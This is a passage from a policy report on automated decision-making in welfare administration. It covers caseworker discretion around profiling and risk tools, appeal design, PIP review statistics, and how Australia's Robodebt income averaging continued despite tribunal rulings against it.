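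Snow found five conditions that tended to separate the practitioners who combined the tool with their judgement from those who ignored it:

- They understood what data the tool used and what it predicted.
- They accepted that human judgement has limits.
- They thought the tool helped them do their job.
- They had been able to suggest improvements or adapt how they used it.
- The tool usually agreed with what they expected.

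Some people rejected a tool because they wrongly believed it could not take account of case notes, when both of the AI tools in the study did. The fifth condition, that the tool agrees with the official, is also a poor reason for trust, because the tool may share the official's mistakes.

The experiences of two practitioners who used the same tool show why feedback may matter. The tool was simple and rule-based, and its records were out of date. One practitioner went to a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged, and learned that the child had died. She complained repeatedly about the data, saw no improvement and stopped using the tool. The other also knew the records were out of date, but she had a way to work around the problem. She joined a pilot to update the data, and she sent the names of flagged children to partner organisations two weeks before meetings so they had time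 to find recent information.

Practitioners who had received the same training on the same tool ranged from very well informed to almost ignorant of how it worked, possibly because people who already like a tool take more trouble to learn about it. Years of experience made no visible difference to their understanding, though 13 people are too few to rule one out.

Another limit of the study is that practitioners at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in their everyday work, so they were predicting their own behaviour. People may also defer without noticing it, as the woman with the five flags did. Combining a tool with one's own judgement does not guarantee a better decision. Seven of the nine who did so also showed signs of bias. For example, some said they would treat a low-risk child more cautiously because a similar child had turned out to be a victim of abuse the week before.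 Snow concedes that this could partly be a reasonable response to new evidence.

In *How Context Matters* (*Journal of European Social Policy*), Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too heavily on software. The article adds four kinds of external influence: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Snow's conditions are mostly about what a practitioner thinks of the tool, so the two accounts complement each other. For example, a counsellor may understand the software perfectly but still be constrained by having only five minutes per person.

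The difference in circumstances might also explain why deference was rare among Snow's interviewees and overrides were rare in Poland. The tools Snow studied gave advice, and at least one practitioner said her office had told staff not to base decisions solely on the score. In Poland, the software's profile stood unless a counsellor typed a reason for changing it. However, Sztandar-Sztanderska's article draws on the same Polish scheme as the earlier studies, so it develops their explanation but does not test it in a second country.

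Managers can give officials access to a case file more easily than they can help them understand how the system produced its result. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could at least compare an unexplained score with the family's records, but an official considering an exception also needs to know what the result was based on. If a homeless man's profile depended on a single answer about his health, a counsellor who knew this could judge whether the answer deserved so much weight.

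### Contact with the citizen: social assistance in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, a benefit for people who cannot otherwise support themselves. Residents have been able to apply online since 2015, and software has made decisions since 2017. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, report that the software handles 30% of online applications alone and does at least part of the work on 85%.

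The software logs in to the municipality's case system as a caseworker would. It copies the applicant's details, checks them against other agencies' benefit records and confirms that the applicant has an activity plan. The plan lists the steps the applicant has agreed to take towards supporting themselves, such as applying for jobs.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Checking income and calculating the payment | Software |
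| Granting straightforward applications | Software |
| Agreeing the activity plan | A caseworker who meets the applicant |
| Complicated applications and refusals | A caseworker |
| Reviewing a decision after an appeal | A caseworker |

The software has thus taken over much of the discretion about money, while caseworkers have kept most of the discretion about what an applicant must do. Caseworkers can still affect payments, because the software pays only people with a valid plan. For example, the plan for someone with a drug addiction might include contact with a clinic instead of job applications, and a specialist caseworker takes over such cases. A caseworker can therefore respond to a person's circumstances before the software decides, without entering anything false. This does not help Carla, whose problem is the income limit.

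The caseworkers who handle the money no longer meet applicants in person. One of them welcomed this, saying that staff were now "neutral" and could concentrate on the rules instead of on people who might be disappointed, angry or threatening. Distance probably reduces favouritism, but it also makes exceptions less likely, because the person who hears about an applicant's difficulties does not decide on the payment. The arrangement can respond to hardship only if the caseworker who meets the applicant can send the case to someone with the power to act on it.

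Fear of blame also affected appeals. Help-desk staff explained refusals and told people how to appeal, but would not write the appeal for them. "We cannot be held responsible if the appeal is unsuccessful," one said. This is understandable, but it leaves people who write badly with less help, even when a human is available.

Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen conclude that automation mostly supported the staff's professional and ethical values. Their evidence comes from 11 interviews with the municipality's politicians, managers and staff, and from its reports. They did not interview applicants or check whether decisions were fair. Staff said they had more time for difficult cases, but the researchers warn that a municipality could instead use automation to hire less qualified people or cut its budget. Managers who want officials to spend the saved time on difficult cases have to reserve it for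 that work. New systems also often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities, according to AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare.

### Adjusting the facts

When officials cannot easily depart from a system's result openly, some change the data they enter. One question in Poland's profiling system asked why a person found it hard to take up work, but its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. A counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whom employers rejected for having no address. Other counsellors kept asking questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health. Some made sure that homeless people were placed in profile III whatever their score. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that some clerks also adjusted the profile to match what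 the unemployed person expected.

Officials who tick the nearest answer are honestly trying to fit a real problem onto a bad form, but those who choose the profile first and then pick answers to produce it are overriding the system in a way nobody can see.

The best argument for adjustment is that it can help someone immediately. A counsellor who gets a person into profile II this way spares them a scheme with no appeal. Paraciani and Rizza's *Digital and analogical discretion* analyses interviews in Italy with 15 labour inspectors and 12 caseworkers in services for older people, most of whom described breaking procedure. One inspector was supposed to send people to an online form, but filled it in with a worker whose Italian was too weak to do it alone. A caseworker treated telephone calls from older people as formal requests and entered them online later. Neither was dealing with an automated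 decision. Both broke procedure but recorded true facts, which is much easier to defend than making a false entry.

The worker in the first example was making his third visit outside counter hours. Someone who gave up after the first visit, or met a stricter inspector, would have received nothing. Adjustment depends even more than a formal exception on persistence and the official's sympathy, because nobody can compare the cases afterwards.

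Officials can also use the same freedom in ways that harm people. A counsellor who ticks false answers to place a homeless man in profile III may believe she is sparing him pointless appointments, but she also cuts him off from nearly all the help available. He cannot see which answers she ticked, and if they stay in his file, another official may later rely on them or accuse him of lying.

Secrecy also hides the rule's faults from the people who could fix them. In an invented example, counsellors handle 1,000 cases and disagree with the software in 60. They openly override six profiles, secretly adjust the answers in 30 cases and accept the software's result in the other 24. The ministry sees an override rate of 0.6% and concludes that its staff almost always agree with the software, although they disagree with it in 6% of cases.

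Unlike the Dutch student grants clerks, Polish counsellors had a lawful way to change the result, but it took longer and drew attention. Forbidding staff in such an office to adjust the facts would prevent some dishonesty but also some mercy. Making the lawful route quicker would give them much less reason to adjust the facts.

Officials cannot make adjustments once the data come directly from other agencies. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that a frontline official could soften a rule in one case, but an agency can soften a coded rule only by redesigning the system. Dedyaev compares six American state and county systems and finds that they move towards control more easily than back towards support. Agencies can count the money they save and the violations they detect within a budget year, but they can hardly count the crises their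 support prevented. Michigan switched on MiDAS, its system for detecting unemployment fraud, with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

Dedyaev selected these cases to trace how such drift happens, so they do not show how common it is. The claim about redesign is also too strong for software with a separate entry for exceptions, which lets an official soften the rule for one person without a programmer's help. But someone has to ask for that entry when the agency orders the system, usually long before any official has met a case that needs it.

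### The choices a manager faces

A manager with a fixed number of staff can give every case slightly more time or reserve time for a few. In the Polish office with 65 interviews a day, an hour and a half of extra staff time would add only 83 seconds to each interview, or allow three half-hour conversations. The longer conversations are better for exceptions, provided that both counsellors and claimants can ask for one. The Polish interviews strongly suggest that lack of time keeps officials from using their judgement, but none of these studies varied the time per case, so they don't show how much is enough.

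Officials should still give reasons when they depart from a result, but managers can decide how much work that takes. A short list of common grounds with space for a few sentences would take less time than a full written justification. The agency could also ask officials for reasons in a sample of cases where they accept the result. The Polish evidence supports reducing the difference in effort between agreeing and disagreeing, although none of these studies tested either remedy.

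Managers can use records of overrides to learn or to discipline staff, and staff will assume the records are for discipline unless managers show otherwise. A manager could discuss the automated results that officials accepted and those they changed in the same meetings, and promise in writing to take responsibility for overrides made in good faith. Deleting the records would also reduce fear, but it would make unequal treatment much harder to find.

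The Polish case shows the risk of tying staff bonuses to results that officials can improve by choosing people who are easier to help. If a manager cannot abolish such a target, the next best choice is to leave exceptional cases out of it. Officials' bonuses then don't depend on whether the people they make exceptions for succeed, so they have no financial reason to favour people who would succeed anyway over those who may not.

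Snow's interviews give managers some reason to spend less on repeating the same course and more on letting officials report faults and see them fixed. Snow interviewed only 13 people, so the evidence is weak, but the change costs little and the data it produces would be enough to justify it. Officials also need to practise on cases where the rule is correct but the result is still harsh, because a course on how the software works only teaches them to find errors.

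Contact with citizens involves the hardest trade-off. Officials who meet applicants learn things the form leaves out, but they may be more easily swayed, and they treat people less evenly than officials who only read the file. A manager could let the official who holds the meeting propose an exception and require approval from a colleague who has not met the applicant. This would take too much staff time for every claim, but an office that makes exceptions in 1% of its cases could manage it.

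## Designing an appeal people can use

When a caseworker refuses Anna, or leaves the software's refusal unchanged, she can still appeal. A second person can then correct her record or, if the law allows it, make an exception. Whether her case reaches that person depends on many small choices by the agency, beginning with how it tells her about the refusal.

Two hypothetical cases show how these choices differ between countries. In *Case 1*, Zußner, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the law of ten countries and the EU to Mrs Ratatouille, a restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The platform blocks her application without naming the requirement she has failed, and the office tells her that this counts as a formal refusal. Their *Case 2* (2026) concerns Ms Tramp, who wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. After an AI program gives a negative opinion,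 the authority refuses the licence as "contrary to the public interest" and will not let her see the program.

### Notice and reasons

Mrs Ratatouille has only a message on a screen, so she first has to establish that it is a decision she can appeal. A Dutch applicant for pandemic support had the same problem. The online form stopped him with a message that his housing costs were too low, and the authority argued that his screenshot of the message was not a decision. In 2022 an Amsterdam court ruled that the message was a decision because it denied him the support. An agency can avoid such disputes if its software issues a dated decision whenever it blocks an application.

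Australian law is stricter about what people can appeal. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains that people can generally challenge only the final outcome of a process. They cannot challenge the algorithm that sorts unemployed people into different employment services, even though the sorting affects what they must do to keep their payments. Carney would allow appeals against it, but not individual appeals against software that selects cases for fraud investigation, because a human investigator also has to choose whom to look at first. Being selected can still be a burden, but one claimant's appeal is a poor way to discover that a model selects some groups too often, and Carney would leave that to a regulator.

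Under the Australian government's guidance *Contestability*, agencies should tell people when an AI system has materially influenced a decision that significantly affects them, even if the system only made a recommendation to an official. The notice should explain how to challenge the decision, and the agency needs someone who can answer questions in a court or tribunal about the system's part in it. The guidance covers only AI, so an agency could read it as excluding simple rules-based programs. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies any use of a computer program to make significant decisions, but not how the program works. Few people will read a privacy policy before they have a grievance. Carney wants agencies to give notice as soon as it is useful to the person, and to repeat it at each later stage.

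The most useful reasons are specific. In its letter to Anna, the agency should list each payment it counted and give the rule on when wages count. It should also tell her whether anyone may make an exception and how to ask for one.

Ms Tramp would learn very different things in different countries. The table covers seven of the legal systems in *Case 2*.

| Country | What she can find out | Can the authority supply its reasons later, in court? |
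|---|---|---|
| Austria | The factors behind the refusal, but not normally the source code | This does not cure the defect, but the court decides the case itself |
| China | Why she failed the legal criteria, and the program unless it is a state or trade secret | No |
| Germany | The logic of the program | Only its true reasons, and they cannot cure unlawful automation |
| Italy | The source code and an explanation | An explanatory note is allowed, but may not save the decision |
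| Netherlands | The choices, data and assumptions used in her case | Yes, and the refusal may then stand in practice |
| United Kingdom | Uncertain if a private company owns the program | It may clarify its reasons but not normally replace them |
| United States | Very little if a private company built the program | No |

Italian courts treat source code as an administrative document that an affected person may see. In the German answer, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think that disclosing the code is probably "neither necessary nor sufficient", because Ms Tramp could not read it and a self-learning program contains no clear rule to find. She needs to know which factors counted against her. But independent experts need the code to check whether the program treats kiosk owners badly in general, and Carney argues that in welfare they should get it without exceptions for commercial secrets.

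The argument for accepting late reasons is that Ms Tramp gains little by winning a new decision if the authority can lawfully refuse her again the next day. But an official who writes the reasons after she has sued may invent some that had nothing to do with the program's output. A Dutch court can annul the refusal for lack of reasons but uphold its effects if the authority later justifies it, so Ms Tramp could win her case and still not get a licence.

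### Deadlines, help and money

Claimants of Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a UK benefit that helps with the extra costs of a disability, have one of the shorter deadlines. They must ask for an internal review within one month of the date of the decision, although the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may accept a late request if there is a good reason. Short deadlines make sense where other people rely on a decision, as neighbours do when a council refuses a building permit, but a late benefit appeal mainly inconveniences the agency. In the DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), a claimant who never challenged a refusal complained of waiting 12 weeks for someone to call back. Anyone who waits that long for an explanation before appealing will miss a one-month deadline, so an agency could count the deadline from the day the person receives full reasons.

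Claimants in the same study relied on relatives, friends, charities and a Facebook group to understand what to do. Some had trouble printing and posting evidence, and people with anxiety found it stressful to ask for a review by telephone. Claimants suggested an online form for those who want one, and a paper form in the same envelope as the decision. Both are cheap, but helping people argue their case costs more. The agency's own staff know the rules but may be reluctant to build a case against a colleague, like the help-desk workers in Trelleborg who explained appeals but would not write them. An independent adviser doesn't have this conflict but needs funding.

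Fees discourage weak appeals, but they also stop strong ones by people who cannot pay. The UK's immigration tribunal struck out 17% of the appeals it closed between April and June 2026 because nobody had paid the fee, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). A year earlier the share was 9%. Australia's tribunal charges nothing for social security cases.

Claimants also need money to live on while they appeal. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare recipient is entitled to a hearing before the payments stop. Someone refused from the outset, like Mrs Ratatouille, has a weaker claim to this protection. In the UK, social security appeals that closed between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. Over that time, a claimant seeking the standard rate for help with daily living under PIP, £76.70 a week, would go without about £2,840. A claimant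 who wins will get this money as arrears, but too late to pay the rent on time.

If the agency instead pays 100 people at this rate until the tribunal decides, and 60 of them win, the payments total about £284,000. The agency would have owed the winners £170,000 of this anyway, so the extra cost is the £114,000 that goes to the other 40, plus whatever it pays to people who appeal only to keep the money coming. If the agency recovers the money from those who lose, cautious people will turn the payments down. The case for paying is strongest when an agency stops an existing benefit, because the person has already planned their rent and food around it. For new claims, a smaller emergency payment may be enough.

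### What each kind of review can change

Internal review, merits review and judicial review differ most when someone asks for an exception. In the table, Anna has the duplicated payslip, and Carla's employer overpaid her in December.

| | Internal review | Merits review | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Another official of the same body | A tribunal | A court |
| Can it correct Anna's income? | Yes | Yes | Usually by sending the case back |
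| Can it pay Carla under a hardship clause? | Yes, if the reviewer holds the power | Yes, if the tribunal may use the agency's powers | Usually not, but it can order the agency to consider her properly |
| Can it pay Carla if the law allows no exceptions? | No | No | Only if a higher rule, such as a human right, overrides the limit |
| Main advantage | Quick and cheap | Independent, and can settle the case | Can stop an unlawful practice |

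Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal shows how wide merits review can be. Carney describes how it takes the place of the original decision-maker, looks at the facts again and makes the "correct or preferable" decision. "Preferable" applies where the law allows more than one decision. The tribunal normally follows government policy, but it can depart from policy, though not from a statute, if there are strong reasons in the individual case.

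In Germany, an applicant may have a better chance of getting an exception before she goes to court. In states that keep the objection procedure, an administrative official reconsiders whether the decision was both lawful and sensible. The court later reviews only whether it was lawful. If the authority could lawfully either pay Carla or refuse her, the objection may be her last chance to persuade someone to be generous, because the court will order payment only if no other outcome would be lawful.

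These differences determine whether Mrs Ratatouille gets her €5,000 bonus or only a new decision. An Austrian court would have to find the facts and decide on the bonus itself. A German court would grant it if she met the conditions. If the authority still had discretion, the court would tell it to decide again without the algorithm. In France she could have the refusal annulled because the authority had not told her about the algorithm, but this alone would not show that she was entitled to the bonus. In the United Kingdom she would have strong grounds for judicial review. An American court might dismiss her claim without ruling on the merits. One dismissed the claim of a man who blamed a computer error for the loss of his pandemic stimulus payment, because he had not shown a sufficient injury.

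Whether the platform used fixed rules or machine learning would make no legal difference in most of the countries in *Case 1*. According to the EU and Italian answers, it does make a practical difference, because a court can reconstruct what fixed rules did but may be unable to reconstruct what a trained model did.

Judicial review is also hard to obtain. Between April and June 2026, UK judges decided about 1,200 applications for judicial review in immigration cases and let 14% proceed to a full hearing, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. They decided only 34 cases at full hearings in those three months, and applicants won 47% of them.

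### How many people challenge decisions

The UK publishes results for each stage of a PIP claim. A health professional recommends a score for each everyday activity, and a DWP case manager, not software, decides the claim. But the last step works much like Anna's income limit, because a claimant needs eight points for the standard rate. Successful appeals therefore correct the original decision, since a tribunal can find that someone who got six points should have had eight, but it cannot pay a person who properly scores seven.

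The figures below come from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). They cover decisions in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025, and challenges to those decisions up to March 2026.

| | First decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Requests for internal review | 710,000 (20%) | 300,000 (12%) |
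| Internal reviews that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Decisions that people appealed to the tribunal | 7% | 4% |
| Appeals where the DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Success rate at a hearing | 65% | 80% |
| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

The 65% covers only people who persisted through two stages, so a critic can't use it to show that most decisions are wrong. A minister could quote the 3% to suggest that nearly all decisions are right, but that figure counts every unchallenged decision as correct. It will also probably rise, because some recent appeals were still waiting for a hearing.

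The low rate of change at internal review is harder to defend. In 19% of appeals against first decisions, the DWP changed its decision after the claimant appealed but before the tribunal heard the case. Some claimants may have sent new evidence by then, but the department could presumably have settled other cases at internal review. In 2019 it began to contact claimants during internal reviews to ask for more evidence. Over that year, the share of all PIP reviews that changed an award rose from 23% to 39%. The rise suggests that a reviewer who telephones the claimant finds more errors than one who only rereads the file, although this was not a controlled trial and the share has since fallen to 26%.

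Tribunals are meant to be quicker and more accessible than traditional courts, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026) notes. Between April and June 2026, the UK's social security tribunal received 46,000 appeals, 55% more than a year earlier, but closed only 31,000. About 129,000 were waiting at the end of June, though the official count may be about 5,000 too high. Claimants won 60% of the cases that went to a hearing. The rate was 67% for Personal Independence Payment and 45% for Universal Credit.

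### Why people do not appeal

Four out of five first decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP) led to no request for review. Many of these claimants had no reason to complain, since the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made an award in 54% of cases. To find out about the others, the DWP interviewed 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not challenged their decision.

Some claimants did not ask for a review because they were satisfied. Others were worn out by the application or believed that a review would change nothing. One could not remember the letter mentioning a right to challenge. Another knew about the right and understood the deadline and what to do, but still did not ask for a review, despite having scored no points. Language problems also affected whether people asked for a review.

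People who did challenge a decision often acted out of frustration, especially if they had scored zero or felt that the letter belittled their experience. Some wanted to complain more than to change the result. The researchers did not find out who won, and 37 interviews cannot show how common each reason is. The interviews suggest that energy, support and anger influence who appeals, and none of these is a reliable sign that the agency made a mistake. Kinder letters might even reduce the number of appeals without improving the agency's decisions.

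### From 100,000 decisions to the errors put right

A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. To keep the example simple, reviewers and the tribunal never change a correct decision.

| Stage | Wrong decisions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The agency decides | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| The person asks for an internal review | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The reviewer changes the result | 600 | 0 |
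| The person appeals to the tribunal | 500 | 100 |
| The tribunal changes the result | 350 | 0 |

Appellants win 350 of the 600 tribunal cases, or 58%. Together, the reviewers and the tribunal correct 950 wrong decisions and leave 9,050 in place.

Suppose a second agency makes only 2,500 wrong decisions, and 2,000 of those people ask for a review. If everything afterwards goes as before, the tribunal again hears 600 cases and appellants again win 58%. But this agency leaves 1,550 errors in place, while the first left 9,050. Nobody could see this difference in their appeal statistics. To estimate it, each agency would have to re-examine a random sample of its unchallenged decisions.

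These figures also leave out people who need an exception. If the rule fits 2% of cases badly, 2,000 of the decisions counted as right are harsh. Without a hardship clause, those people lose at every stage.

The first agency could improve its appeals in several ways.

| Change | Extra errors put right | Tribunal cases, compared with 600 now |
|---|---|---|
| The tribunal corrects every error it hears | 150 | 600 |
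| Reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see, not 30% | 450 | About 390 |
| 3,000 wrongly refused people ask for a review, not 2,000 | 475 | 850 |
| Every unsuccessful review goes to the tribunal automatically | 630 | 3,400 |

Forwarding unsuccessful reviews to the tribunal automatically helps the most people, because 900 people whom the reviewer wrongly turned down would otherwise give up. It also gives the tribunal nearly six times as many cases, most without merit, so everyone would wait longer. Better internal review corrects almost as many errors as persuading another thousand people to request a review, and it reduces the tribunal's work. It is probably the best place to start for an agency with a backlog. Abolishing internal review would remove a tiring step for claimants, but all 4,000 cases would go straight to the tribunal.

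### Repairing the decision for everyone else

Even a well-designed appeal helps only the person who brings it, unless the agency looks for others with the same problem. Carney considers whether Australia could do this after Robodebt, a scheme that raised 794,000 unlawful welfare debts. Only about one in 2,000 of those debts reached external merits review. Nobody knows how many people sought internal review, because the department did not label the cases.

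In a thought experiment, he imagines a new scheme with Robodebt's faults but no obvious illegality. He asks whether people would know that a computer was involved, whether they could get a review, whether one person's success would lead to action for others, and whether the government would then put things right. He finds that individual appeals have improved since the scandal but doubts that they could stop a fault on this scale. Officials had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and the automated scheme raised 20,000 a week. At that rate, if a tribunal took six months to decide the first appeal, the scheme would raise another half a million debts in the meantime.

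The tribunal's president can now refer a recurring problem to ministers, the department and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The department must tell the council within three months what it has done, but it does not have to fix the problem. The first referral concerned software that had put people's earnings in the wrong fortnight, causing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. The department had already paused recovering debts. The council declined to hold an inquiry, and the government eventually settled the matter with retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme.

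Carney therefore wants an independent body to monitor automated systems continuously and hear individual complaints. He also wants governments to introduce large schemes as trials that they can still change. His argument is legal and political, and nobody has tested whether such a body would act faster than a tribunal. But software does work faster than appeals, and an agency could narrow that gap with a simple rule. Whenever a reviewer or tribunal corrects an error that software made, someone must search for every other case with the same error and correct those too. After correcting Anna's duplicated payslip, for example, the agency would search for other cases in which an employer reported the same month twice.

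### Appeals, supervision or referral

Officials could also catch errors before a decision goes out. In the invented agency with 10,000 errors, suppose an official spends five minutes on each of the 100,000 files and catches one in five of the errors. This takes about 8,300 hours and corrects 2,000 decisions, or roughly four hours each. If an internal review takes two hours and a tribunal case takes ten, the appeals take 14,000 hours to correct 950 decisions, or nearly 15 hours each. Checking every file also protects people who would never appeal. But an official with five minutes may accept the software's result, as the Polish counsellors did.

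A cheaper method is to have the software refer unusual cases to an official and decide the rest. The Estonian forestry authority uses a similar method, according to *Case 2*. Its system checks whether a notice of felling meets the rules and passes problem cases to a person, who follows the full procedure. In 2022 a court in Tallinn heard challenges to felling decisions, brought with the support of a non-governmental organisation. The complainants argued, among other things, that the authority should have used the full procedure instead of the simplified automatic one. The court accepted the arrangement, but it would have found for the complainants if they had shown that the system failed to identify a case it should have referred.

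Suppose the invented agency's software refers 5,000 files to officials, and 2,000 of them contain errors. If officials spend half an hour on each file and correct 70% of the errors, they make 1,400 corrections in 2,500 hours, or less than two hours per correction. This result depends on how well the software selects files that contain errors. If only 250 of the 5,000 did, each correction would take about 14 hours, almost as long as one made through an appeal.

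An agency could use a simple referral rule, such as sending an official every case where income is within 5% of the limit. That would include Anna and Ben at €20,400. It would also identify some people who need an exception and some who need a correction before they complain. But the official would see only a figure slightly above the limit. Anna has to explain the late wages herself, so someone should call her before refusing the claim. She still needs an appeal in case nobody calls.

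Carney objects to matching safeguards to the size of the risk, because the fortnightly errors in people's earnings looked trivial individually but added up to large ones over the years. That is a good reason to check samples of even the smallest decisions, but not for an official to review every late fee. But an official should read the file and speak to the tenant before an agency stops rent support, since an appeal may take 37 weeks.

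## Why appeals failed to stop three faulty systems

People in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands could appeal against demands to repay benefits, yet the wrongful demands continued. In Australia and Michigan, most appeal decisions went against the agency, but it kept using the same method. In the Netherlands, parents kept losing because the courts agreed with the tax authority's interpretation of the law.

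### Robodebt: how an average became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients with part-time or casual work had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only totals that employers had reported for longer periods. The scheme's software spread each total evenly over the fortnights in its period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

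Mia, an invented worker, earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of A$600 and truthfully reports no earnings. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, so Mia was paid correctly and owes nothing. But her employer has reported A$20,800 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get A$800 a fortnight. On that figure, her benefit should have been A$300 lower each fortnight, so she appears to owe 13 × A$300, or A$3,900. The department's 10% "recovery fee" brings the demand to A$4,290.

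Someone who earned A$800 every fortnight while on the benefit and hid it would have the same A$20,800 on record, but would really owe A$3,900. An official could tell the two cases apart from payslips, but not from the annual total. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved a first settlement for the victims, Murphy (2021) wrote that senior officials and the minister should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits work irregularly. Professor Whiteford, who later analysed the scheme's data for a Royal Commission, had warned about the problem in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

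Before Robodebt, the department also compared tax and benefit records, but officials checked the results. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. One call to Mia's employer would have settled her case. Under Robodebt, she received an income figure and had to disprove it herself. If she did not reply, or the department was not satisfied with her explanation, it raised the debt and could take the money from her benefits or tax refund.

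IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Staff checks would not have made income averaging lawful. Officials ordered to accept the averages would have raised the same false debts, but far more slowly, and some would have telephoned to check. The automated Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected A$751 million of it.

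### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop it

After an internal review, a person could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could set it aside. Between 2016 and 2022, members at the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to Kyrou. Some of those 114 cases may have had unusual facts. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so a claimant who lost could not know that about four in five decisions had gone the other way.

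Carney, who later proposed reforms to welfare appeals, was one of these members. Before a ruling in March 2017, he required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a legal debt. The department found no grounds to challenge the ruling. The government's own rules for fair conduct in litigation required it to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not. It kept averaging on the basis that not every member had rejected the method.

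That position has some merit, since a first-tier decision settles a single case and no agency can redesign a national scheme whenever one tribunal member disagrees with it. However, a department that sincerely thought the law was unsettled could have asked the tribunal's second tier to settle it. Second-tier decisions were usually public. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against one such appeal warned that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

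The rulings also did not reach the people inside the department who could have acted on them. The department's secretary, its most senior official, had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody passed them on. The official who ran internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Claimants had to go through her reviewers before they could appeal to the tribunal.

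Averaging stopped in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's ruling. That month, lawyers filed a class action, and the government conceded a separate Federal Court case about one woman's debt. Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. At the time, there was little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the victims added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which means deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

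In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which added A$475 million in compensation to the earlier payments. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued for a Robodebt. No court tried the misfeasance claim, but Beach wrote that Robodebt's lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017.

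### What became of the Royal Commission's recommendations

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear path to review, agencies would explain on their websites how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle, including those for the framework and the monitoring body (University of Technology Sydney, 2023).

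The framework still does not exist. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing it. The article also describes a bill that would let computers make "evaluative determinations" about disability support, including ones that involve discretion.

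In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government is unlikely to support it because it is working on its own safeguards, according to an article reproduced in her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). OPAX's bill tracker, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no progress since she introduced it.

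Agencies did not need a new law to tell people about their software, but few have done so. For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions.

Parliament moved faster on tribunal rulings. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. It must publish any decision that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The president can also send a case of wider importance to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy president. Other members must consider the panel's decisions in similar cases but do not have to follow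 them.

Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these plans, was confident that they would prevent another Robodebt. He thought that under the new law the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. But Parliament later changed the bill. The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* explains that neither side in a social security case can apply to the panel, so a case gets there only if the president refers it. A lawyer who spots a general fault must therefore rely on tribunal staff or members to notice it too, among the 3,754 social security cases that arrived in the first seven and a half months.

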